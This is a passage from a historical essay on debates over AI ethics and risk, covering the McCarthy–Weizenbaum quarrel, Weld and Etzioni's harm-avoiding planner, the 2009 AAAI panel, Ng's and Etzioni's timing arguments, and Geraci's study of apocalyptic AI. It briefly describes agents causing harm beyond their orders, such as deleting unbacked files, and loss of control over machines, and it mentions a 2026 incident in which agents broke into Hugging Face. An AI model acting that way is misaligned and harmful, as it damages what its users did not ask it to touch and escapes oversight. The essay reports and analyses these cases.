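McCarthy was also partly right to link Weizenbaum with other critics of technology. His review associated the book with Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, all well-known critics of technological society. Later writers have often portrayed Weizenbaum as a computer scientist who stood alone in criticizing computers, but his correspondence with Mumford places him among a wider group of critics. McCarthy's association therefore holds up historically for at least one of the three names. It counts against the book only if Mumford was wrong, and McCarthy conceded that he had not shown this.

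McCarthy said that he should reformulate his comment about academic politics. He thought that the linguists around Noam Chomsky at MIT behaved arrogantly toward computational linguists, who write programs that process language, and refused to acknowledge their contributions. He also thought that Weizenbaum had gone along with dismissing these researchers as hackers, even though his book acknowledged the scientific value of much of their work. "Whether Weizenbaum intends it specifically or not", McCarthy wrote, this confirmed the view that MIT's linguistics department need not look beyond its own followers when it made appointments. He added that an advertisement in *Scientific American* carried an endorsement from Victor Weisskopf, a prominent MIT physicist, which he took as a sign that the book was effective.

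This reply improved on the draft by alleging an effect, which could be real whatever Weizenbaum wanted, rather than a motive. The evidence was still thin, since a physicist's praise is little guide to whom linguists hire, and McCarthy named no appointment that the book had influenced. He also still described Weizenbaum and Chomsky as members of a "mutual admiration society". His accusation was a local form of the careerism charge, with posts for allies as the supposed reward.

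McCarthy ended by proposing a public debate, preferably at MIT. He wanted, if possible, to leave out the merits of the Defense Department, the intellectual sources of either man's views, and academic politics, which together included much of what had offended Weizenbaum in the draft. His suggested questions included whether a computer can ever understand humans and whether anyone can properly call scientific research obscene.

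### Would-be priests

McCarthy was troubled less by the new left than by Weizenbaum's use of the word "obscene" for computer psychiatry, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was working on. He argued that once people consider a line of research obscene, some will ask how to prevent it. He thought that the technology assessment movement, which wanted new technologies scrutinized in advance, was wrongly seeking the power to approve scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity, whether scientists had reason to fear what might follow if Senator Kennedy read Weizenbaum's remark about scientists who "prattle on about 'knowledge for its own sake'", and whether Weizenbaum thought that existing support for AI research should continue.

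The argument about priests began with a sentence in Weizenbaum's book, which says that people with a secure sense of their own identity "do not need to ask what they should do". In his draft, McCarthy called this menacing because applying it to a particular case would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum found this reading baffling. He had just described how people constantly ask experts what to do, and his point was that they need no expert guidance on moral questions. He said the sentence was, on its face, an argument that no priesthood is ever necessary.

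After rereading the passage, McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum did not mean to set himself up as a judge of other people's self-knowledge. He still made the more modest claim that a vague statement attracts "would-be priests" whenever a social group attaches great importance to it. He had seen this in encounter groups, the group therapy sessions then in fashion, where people used the question "who and what am I?" to put others in a position where every answer was trivial or wrong. This objection is about how others might use Weizenbaum's principle, so it does not depend on Weizenbaum's character.

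The objection is also a good one, and Buchanan, who thought the book deserved discussion, reached it differently. He pointed out that the idea of the whole person is hard to apply, because people are sometimes better off anonymous, as when they vote. Weizenbaum said he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, and that they should have the courage to say no when an "inner voice" tells them an act is wrong. Buchanan replied that nobody knows what another person's conscience is telling him, so hearing that he consulted it is not very reassuring.

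The strongest evidence for the charge of moralism is a passage on recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genes from different organisms. Weizenbaum suggested that the duty to exempt life from "the madness of treating everything as an object" might be reason enough to stop such research, and asked why anyone should have to explain it. Buchanan called this an irrational sentiment and argued that the public and its legislators cannot make an informed decision if scientists give no reasons for halting or continuing a line of research. Weizenbaum did make the mistake here of passing judgment without arguing about effects, but he avoided it when he wrote about machine therapy, where he described the harm he expected and how it would come about.

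McCarthy's fear also applies to his own proposal. He was willing to consider computer psychiatry if its makers took the precautions customary in medicine for testing effectiveness and side effects. Someone has to enforce those precautions, and people who can stop a trial hold a power of approval over research. The two men's safeguards differ in how precisely they are stated, which is a reason to make a moral principle clearer before anyone enforces it. In practice the two men were closer than their language suggested. McCarthy knew of no computer therapist he would support, and he thought work on one was premature until researchers understood the mind better.

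### Three milder reviews

Some of McCarthy's colleagues tried to separate Weizenbaum's points from his manner. Kuipers (1976) wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* at MIT's AI laboratory after a short seminar with Weizenbaum. He thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers, and he offered to restate them more calmly. He was not neutral, since he sent his notes to McCarthy and thanked him for a review he considered very well done.

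Kuipers argued that scientists should not confuse descriptions, which can rest on evidence, with prescriptions, which rest on values. He held that a human must answer for whatever a machine does until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He also accepted that an enormous cultural distance would separate an intelligent computer from people. Psychiatrists and judges need to share much of the culture of the people they deal with, so a computer would be unsuitable for those jobs "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". This claim is easier to discuss than an accusation of obscenity, but it is also weaker. If a computer somehow acquired the culture, Kuipers's objection would disappear, while Weizenbaum would still worry about how its patients saw themselves.

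The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, also at Stanford, reviewed the book for the *New York Times Book Review*, which accepted his piece but, as far as he knew, never printed it. The review reached McCarthy in a message titled *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976). It mentions Weizenbaum's personal attacks and his "bludgeoning" of colleagues with twenty-year-old quotations. Lederberg advised readers not to dwell on these, which he attributed to enthusiasm more than malice. He agreed that the early prophecies about AI were wrong. He was also persuaded that compassion and judgment need a lifetime of being human, including the experience of shared love.

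His disagreement with Weizenbaum was over whether the human brain could ever be understood. He called Weizenbaum's view "obscurantism" and argued that such views do harm by disparaging researchers with more modest goals. As an example from his own field, he blamed long delays in understanding DNA on the belief that chemistry could never explain the core of a cell's capacity to reproduce. This is an argument about consequences, but one example from genetics does not show that a similar belief was holding back AI.

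Lederberg's message also included his own harsh claim that those who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow when people neglect their moral responsibility. In the revised text, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote instead that giving up this responsibility, whether to machines or to "super-human abstractions", could ignite the holocaust once again. He also added a paragraph that turned the quarrel over machine therapy into research questions. He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found some use in a dialogue they knew was with themselves, and whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helps. He regarded the existing answers, including his own doubts, as speculation and anecdote.

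Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, told Buchanan in September that he had changed one sentence of the text after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended interpretation. It was probably the sentence about human sacrifices, which a reader could take as a remark about victims, and Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a boy.

SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, printed Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy's review in issue 58 of its bulletin in June. In September Buchanan was preparing a Stanford memo that would collect the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and himself, and he invited Weizenbaum to comment. In a message of 22 September, Weizenbaum (1976) withdrew his response to Lederberg, because Lederberg's revisions had made it out of date. He wanted to keep his response to McCarthy, who seemed "disinclined to modify (I would say 'correct') his review". The message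 is only indirect evidence of the wording McCarthy printed. McCarthy may have softened his remarks on the new left and on tenure, as he had said in April he would, but any changes he made did not satisfy Weizenbaum.

### Characterisation on both sides

Weizenbaum also characterised his opponents. In the reply that called McCarthy's tactics indecent, he described technological enthusiasts who could not conceive of discussing reason without also discussing power, and said that McCarthy was projecting his own preoccupations. He had no more evidence for this than McCarthy had for the story about tenure. He also asked whether McCarthy had a logical calculus in which he had proved Mumford, Roszak and Ellul wrong. This was a jab at McCarthy's remark that only the lack of a powerful enough logical calculus stood in the way of formalising every aspect of the real world, and that he was working on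 one. According to *Idle Worship*, Weizenbaum's book holds that remark up to scorn.

Weizenbaum's best-known portrait is of the compulsive programmers in university computer centres. *The nerd is the enemy of civilisation*, a blog post written the month after his death, traces the passage to his horror at the hacker culture around him at MIT. An insulting description of programmers would normally have nothing to do with whether computers should make decisions, but this one has some relevance because Weizenbaum was claiming that computers change how people see themselves, and programmers who could no longer stop would be an example. The claim that such programmers existed is factual and needs support, so McCarthy was entitled to ask him to name one or two, or at least to estimate how many worked in MIT's two computing laboratories.

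The personal tone continued after the 1976 dispute. In 1983 The New York Review of Books printed an open letter to Weizenbaum from Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose book on Japanese computing he had reviewed. They complained that for a decade he had cast them as either his "favorite charlatans" or his "favorite archfiends", and that his friends in computer science were getting bored.

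In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (May 1986) referred readers to his old review and added little about the book. He was calmer about the policing of science than in 1976, writing that AI had many sources of support and that people who considered it unscientific "hardly ever attempt witch hunts". The two statements can both be true, because he was now writing about scientists and had earlier worried about activists and a senator.

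McCarthy also made the charge of moralism most clearly, in a later argument with Weizenbaum about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for shooting down nuclear missiles. McCarthy believed that the work made nuclear war less likely and would save lives if war came, and he thought that most Americans probably agreed. He argued that Weizenbaum's moral criticism of the researchers was unwarranted unless it dealt with those opinions, and that perhaps Weizenbaum thought the researchers did not sincerely hold them. McCarthy was right that a critic who blames people for their work should address what they believe it will do. But sincere people can still do harm, and Weizenbaum could have dropped the blame and still argued that the research should stop.

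## Science fiction and bad timing in the reception of machine ethics

McCarthy had objected that Weizenbaum's moral principles were too vague for anyone to apply. Researchers in machine ethics tried to state such principles exactly enough for a program to follow, so their critics raised other objections. Some computer scientists regarded the field as science fiction, and others thought it addressed a problem that did not exist yet. Leading figures in AI later told AI risk advocates something similar, that it was too early to worry.

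### Asimov's law as a planning problem

Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, openly took the subject of *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) from fiction. They asked how to make a program obey Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" because they expected society to reject autonomous agents, programs that act on their own, unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

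Their examples were modest. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the machine follows its order and causes harm that the order did not mention.

Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. For a condition C:

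- *dont-disturb(C)* means that wherever C holds in W₀, it must also hold in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- *restore(C)* means that wherever C holds in W₀, it must hold again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself rules this out.

A human order can override a restore constraint, such as one about closing drawers, but not a dont-disturb constraint. Neither kind requires the agent to fix violations that existed before it started. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so a user cannot give it a contradictory set of them.

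In the disk example, the constraint requires every file to either have a copy on tape or still exist. Before the planner adds a delete command, it checks whether the command would break the constraint. If so, it can add a step that copies the file to tape first, or refuse to delete the file and look for another way to free up space.

The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing else changes it while the agent works, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni admitted these limits and asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm. They were also wary of the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An agent that obeyed it might neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers, and they expected users to find its interventions extremely annoying.

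Although the paper borrowed from Asimov, it was part of mainstream AI research. It appeared at the 1994 conference of AAAI, the main American society for AI research, and the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation helped to fund it. The response may have been slow. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) offered a technical answer to the call to arms seven years later.

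### Staying with practical cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, met more resistance. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that when the couple conceived of machine ethics around 2000, most people thought it was science fiction and would remain so for the foreseeable future. He blamed short-sightedness about which behaviour raises ethical questions and how soon machines would be capable of it.

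Michael Anderson said that the Andersons responded by deliberately limiting their research to immediate, practical concerns, in the hope of convincing some people that the need was real. They set out to show that a machine does not have to be fully autonomous to raise ethical questions, that a computer can represent ethics, and that ethical principles can guide a machine's behavior. If his account is right, the science fiction label influenced what the field studied. However, he was recalling this about twenty years later, and he did not name anyone who used the label.

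AAAI took up machine ethics fairly quickly. The Andersons presented a paper at one of its workshops in 2004, and its 2005 Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics brought together computer scientists and philosophers (Anderson and Anderson, *The status of machine ethics*, 2007). In 2009 Oxford University Press published Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*. Wallach and Allen described the subjects of their blog of the same name as computational ethics and the development of artificial moral agents, meaning machines that can make moral decisions (*More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009).

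Fiction remained a convenient way to introduce the subject. In a 2010 Scientific American article, the Andersons brought up Asimov's Three Laws as the answer science fiction fans might expect. Susan Anderson has long argued that the laws are a poor basis for machine ethics, mainly because they rank duties in a fixed order.

### Objections from scholars

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a paper by robotics researchers, points out that proposed systems for ethical reasoning assume the robot already has the relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. The Andersons had knowingly treated the gathering of facts as a separate challenge. That is a reasonable way to divide research, but a robot that cannot recognize surrender may still shoot a surrendering soldier, even if its ethical reasoning is perfect.

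The best-known philosophical attack questioned whether anyone needs moral machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons that people in industry and machine ethics had offered, including preventing harm, winning public trust, preventing immoral use, and creating machines that reason about morality better than people do. They found them inadequate, called for a moratorium on selling such machines, and said it was now up to defenders to provide better reasons.

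Their definition of a moral agent covers only robots whose moral reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security. Weld and Etzioni's file-protecting agent does not qualify, since it only checks a rule, yet it prevents harm. The example helps their case because it shows that preventing harm does not always require a machine that reasons about morality.

The machine ethicists Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) replied that the field aims at two kinds of artificial moral agent, those designed to avoid unethical consequences and those designed to behave ethically. This broader description includes the file-protecting agent, so part of the dispute is over which machines the term "machine ethics" covers. The substantive disagreement is over machines that must weigh one duty against another, such as a care robot whose patient refuses medicine.

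More recently the argument has moved to testing. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that attempts to benchmark the ethics of AI systems currently fail. They would prefer researchers to talk about values, because that requires saying whose values they mean.

### Where the religious language went

The recorded complaints about machine ethics are that it was science fiction, was unnecessary, or ignored practical difficulties. None of these critics called the work religious or its researchers fanatical, though someone may have done so elsewhere. Critics applied religious language to people who predicted the Singularity or an AI catastrophe. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls belief in the Singularity a kind of faith and targets Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had recently convened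 a panel on the future of AI, told the *New York Times* that "technologists are replacing religion", in a passage that Commonweal reproduced. He compared the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

Machine ethicists gave critics little basis for comparing them to a religious movement. They set no date for a transformation of the world, and their examples were about lost files and medical advice. Some were themselves sceptical of the larger warnings about AI. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who signed the 2019 reply, had argued in a 2014 *Guardian* article that AI would not turn into a Frankenstein's monster. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list the article among sceptical sources and note that he thought the issue called for caution but not obsession.

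### The AAAI panel of 2009

Horvitz convened the panel in 2008, while president of AAAI, and chaired it with the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. AAAI asked it to consider "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and whether the field needed research guidelines. After months of discussion by phone and email, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Etzioni and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng among the panel's members. Both later publicly argued that worry about superintelligence was premature.

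*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report published in August. One group had studied near-term challenges and another had studied ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage. The group on "pace, concerns, control" had reviewed earlier writing about the intelligence explosion and research on controlling autonomous systems. The chairs said readers of Asimov might see that research as akin to his laws.

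The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control over machines. The chairs attributed the "radical views" to futurists and science-fiction authors, and named Kurzweil as the leading optimist among them. They did not mention Wiener, or that Good was a statistician. A reader of the report could easily have concluded that the worry came entirely from outside the sciences.

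The control group also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The interim report does not explain why scientists were comfortable. It says only that progress had been fairly smooth and that AI scientists openly called its pace disappointing. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", which makes it harder to see how the panel could have judged the likelihood of one.

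The panel did have concerns about AI. Members agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, a central aim of AI safety. They also warned that malicious software might use learning and reasoning to plan damaging, secretive attacks, and urged research on defences before anyone tried it. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's sceptical passage immediately after introducing his term "AI risk deniers", but the label does not fit a panel that asked for research on privacy, liability and security.

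In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. He noted that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks and that many researchers had moved away from them. According to Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the long-running project of that name grew out of the panel's work.

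### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng gave the timing argument its most quoted form. A February 2015 interview, reprinted as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, has his fullest version. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle the planet in a few hundred years and overcrowd it, and the problem will then be pressing, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. He repeated the comparison in his written answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, and from the two versions his argument runs roughly as follows:

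1. Nobody can see a realistic path from present software to a machine that threatens humanity, and human-level AI will need significantly different ideas.
2. Such a machine is therefore a very long way off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years.
3. Nobody knows how to work productively on the safety of something so remote.
4. Worry about it leads policy makers to neglect problems that AI will cause sooner, above all the loss of jobs.
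5. People should therefore leave the problem for later.

Ng supported the first step with an example from translation. Machines had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people must learn in a very different way. This was good evidence that something was missing in 2015, but it did not show how long the missing ideas would take to find. In his written answer, Ng said everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and nobody could predict when one would come. If so, he had little basis for expecting it to take centuries.

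He could have made a better argument from the record of failed predictions. According to *Popular Science*, Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI within three to eight years. Anyone who had believed them would have started preparing decades too soon. Selman's account of neural networks describes the opposite mistake, in which specialists failed to foresee an advance. Together these cases suggest that a forecast from an AI researcher needs a wide margin of error in both directions.

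Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that criticizes the Mars comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. According to the reply, a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive. This is a fair correction, because what matters is whether people are already working toward the dangerous situation, though it does not show that they are close to it.

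Ng's concern about jobs does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. He complained that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious issue of displaced workers (Stanford GSB, 2017). He offered no figures for how much attention or money the hype had diverted, and a government can study both problems. In 2016 he told an audience in San Francisco that he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to be on one (Fortune, 2016). Seven years earlier he had served on Horvitz's panel, which examined the loss of control over machines.

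### Etzioni's poll

By 2015 the dispute had turned to who believed in the risk. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how critics first said that only internet crackpots took it seriously, and then, after Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates spoke up, that no real experts did. Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking the experts. A researcher could worry about existing systems, as Etzioni had about his own software agents in 1994, and still have doubts about superintelligence.

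According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent Etzioni's anonymous survey in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
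| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, names Geoff Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among the respondents, but calls the question rather ambiguous and warns against drawing many conclusions from such broad answers.

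In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected to Etzioni's reading of the numbers, pointing out that the survey had not asked about a threat to humanity. Russell, one of the best-known people warning of the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years." Bostrom had written that superintelligence might take longer than the experts he surveyed expected, and that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell asked whether Etzioni would dismiss the risks of climate change because they were decades away.

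Dafoe and Russell were right that a date alone doesn't show whether something is dangerous, and their objection refutes the headline. Their own evidence is weaker than it sounds, though. They cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity, but Walsh counted only 29 replies from the hundred. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that the headline could just as well have said that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would also have been an exaggeration, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

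Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a reply printed below Dafoe and Russell's article, Etzioni said he should not have used the quotation and that Bostrom had accepted his apology. Etzioni still wanted to assess the risk using data.

### Unlikely, distant or not yet workable

People who say it is too early to worry may mean that the danger is unlikely, that it is distant, or that nobody can do useful work on it yet, and any of these can be true while the others are false.

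The 2009 panel thought the radical outcomes were unlikely, and the twenty Fellows who answered "never" went further. An advocate can reply that people insure their houses against fires they do not expect, although insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Both the panel's "low likelihood" and an advocate's higher estimate are therefore judgments, and listeners can fairly ask for the reasons behind either.

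Whether distance is a reason to wait depends on how long the safety work will take. If a dangerous machine is T years away and making it safe takes S years, the work has to start within T − S years. If the machine is 200 years away and the work takes 40, people could wait 160 years, and Ng would be right. If the machine is 50 years away, they could wait only 10. Yampolskiy replies that making a machine safe may take longer than making it capable, and that the machine may arrive earlier than expected. His reply is persuasive if T is a few decades or very uncertain, but weak if there are good grounds for thinking it is centuries. There was some disagreement about this even in 2016, when six Fellows chose "in the next 10–25 years."

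In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Michael Littman argued that it was not yet possible to design specific safety mechanisms for AGI. He compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, though he had no objection to raising awareness and exploring possibilities. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond by pointing to the many papers the AI safety community has since published. Those papers alone do not refute him, because research on a hypothetical AGI may be useless to the people who build a real one.

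Weld and Etzioni's work is a more useful test, since they knew that Asimov's robots were beyond their reach and worked on a simple planner instead. Their logical constraints do not transfer easily to systems that learn from data, because these do not keep a list of conditions for a designer to protect. To that extent, Littman was right about mechanisms. But Weld and Etzioni's question, how an agent can carry out an order without damaging things the order did not mention, applies just as well to current systems.

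### The timing argument in 2026

Recent measurements have weakened the claim that the danger is centuries away. METR estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Success on well-defined tasks, mostly in software, is not general intelligence, and a three-year trend may not last. Still, these results count against Ng's 2015 statement that he could see no path at all from the software of the day.

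Sceptical forecasters now expect AGI within decades. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and put its arrival at 2050 if it comes before 2100. The definition is demanding, since the system has to outperform a top professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Most of the Fellows Etzioni surveyed in 2016 answered "more than 25 years", so they may prove right about the date. Arrival in 2050 would leave 24 years for safety work, and nobody knows whether that is enough.

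The claim that nobody can do useful safety work yet is much weaker now that researchers have capable agents to test. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, METR could examine what the agents had done and why. Littman had said that safety has to be addressed in context, and incidents like this one provide some of that context. People still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely, and measuring the length of the tasks a machine can finish does not settle the question.

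## The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Critics of machine ethics called it science fiction, but they used religious language only for people who predicted a Singularity or an AI catastrophe. Scholars of religion also studied the resemblance. In the best-known account, Robert Geraci, then a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, compared the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to superhuman machines, but later writers extended the comparison to people who feared them.

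### What apocalypticism means

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, explain that the word "apocalypse" properly refers to a text reporting a divine revelation. Apocalypticism is the belief, expressed in such texts, that the world will soon be totally transformed and a new order will replace the present one. In everyday speech, an apocalypse is the end of the world through war or some other disaster.

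Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, dates the Jewish and Christian apocalypses from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel. Their writers saw the whole cosmos as a struggle between good and evil and thought evil was winning. Geraci calls the resulting distress alienation. It had political causes, such as foreign rule, but also came from death, which everyone faces. In 1 Enoch, the faithful complain that they hoped to be the head and have become the tail. The writers expected God to step in soon, destroy evil, set up a new kingdom and give the faithful immortal bodies to live in it.

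Apocalyptic believers are optimists because they expect a better world after the disaster. Geraci argues that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are more accurately called "eschatological", or concerned with the end of time, because no better world follows the disaster in them.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted that computing power would keep growing exponentially until machines equalled people and then quickly surpassed them. They thought scientists would by then understand the brain well enough to copy a mind into a machine, which enthusiasts call uploading. They believed a person's identity lies in a pattern in the brain, so the copy would be as good as the original.

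Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, and named the combination Apocalyptic AI. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, matched these elements and some related ones to passages in four main books: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

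| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil, heaven against earth | Mind against body, machines against biology |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer under evil and die | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die; Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death |
| A new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A virtual world that spreads through the universe; Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" |
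| New bodies | Glorified, immortal bodies | Minds copied into robots and later into virtual worlds, where, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine" |
| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Powerful computers simulate the dead closely enough to replace them |
| Certainty | God has ordained the outcome | Evolution and technical progress make the outcome inevitable |

Geraci and Robinson also draw a parallel in the order of events. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec expected machines to give people a comfortable life on earth first, and uploading to come afterwards.

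The comparison fits well on immortality and the new world but less well on evil. The ancient authors saw evil as a moral force with human agents whom God would punish. Moravec complained that brains are slow and bodies die, and nobody is to blame for either. Geraci himself points out that most apocalyptic believers objected only to the bodies of sinful humanity, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil found fault with all biological bodies. The lesser authors in Geraci's group also disagreed about the ending. The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

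### Geraci's evidence and its limits

Geraci took the beliefs from books and used fieldwork to find out how far they had spread. For *Apocalyptic AI*, the 2010 book that shares its title with his article, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online world where people build their own surroundings. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, and quite a few of them knew the ideas from science fiction.

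He also surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30 percent had read at least one of the books. People who answer a survey promoted on a robotics website are probably keener than most, and someone can read Kurzweil without believing him. The fieldwork shows that people who built robots knew the ideas, but is weak evidence that they believed them. Geraci partly accepted this, writing that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" such promises. He thought faith in the Singularity was more common among AI researchers, though his evidence for this was mostly other people's impressions and the topics of conference sessions.

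In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls an email in which Moravec, by then at a start-up that designed warehouse robots, said he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

Geraci argued that the desire to upload minds arose out of a long apocalyptic tradition, and that borrowing its themes gave Moravec's and Kurzweil's books cultural authority. He granted that nobody could have predicted this desire from ancient Christianity. He did not claim that the two men were secretly Christian, since almost all authors of this kind reject the God of the Bible. He mostly left aside whether their predictions were true, and wrote in 2010 that the promises deserved attention because they structured public discussion, "whether or not they are plausible".

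Geraci did not consider mixing religion and technology a defect in itself. He compared the American books with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. He wanted people to notice which religious ideas were shaping their expectations of machines, so that they could debate those ideas. He thought the expectations could affect what governments chose to fund.

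In *Engineering Prophecies*, written in about 2018, he went further and said that the parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he immediately added that Moravec and Kurzweil pointed to measurable progress, which on its face is more promising than claiming that a vision in the night foretells the end of the world.

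Geraci also defines religion broadly. He borrowed a definition from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the way people work out what it means to be human by comparison with what is above and below the human. On that definition, transhumanism, the movement that wants to overcome human limits through technology, is a religion even if its members deny it. Many philosophies and some novels may be religions too. In an interview with AI and Faith, Geraci conceded that a scholar of religion may be inclined to see it everywhere, though he did not think he was far wrong in this case.

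Ali (2019), a lecturer in computing at the Open University, agreed that Geraci had drawn attention to important links between science, technology and religion. In Geraci and Robinson's summary, Ali criticised the analysis for missing the history and politics of race and colonialism.

### Hope and fear

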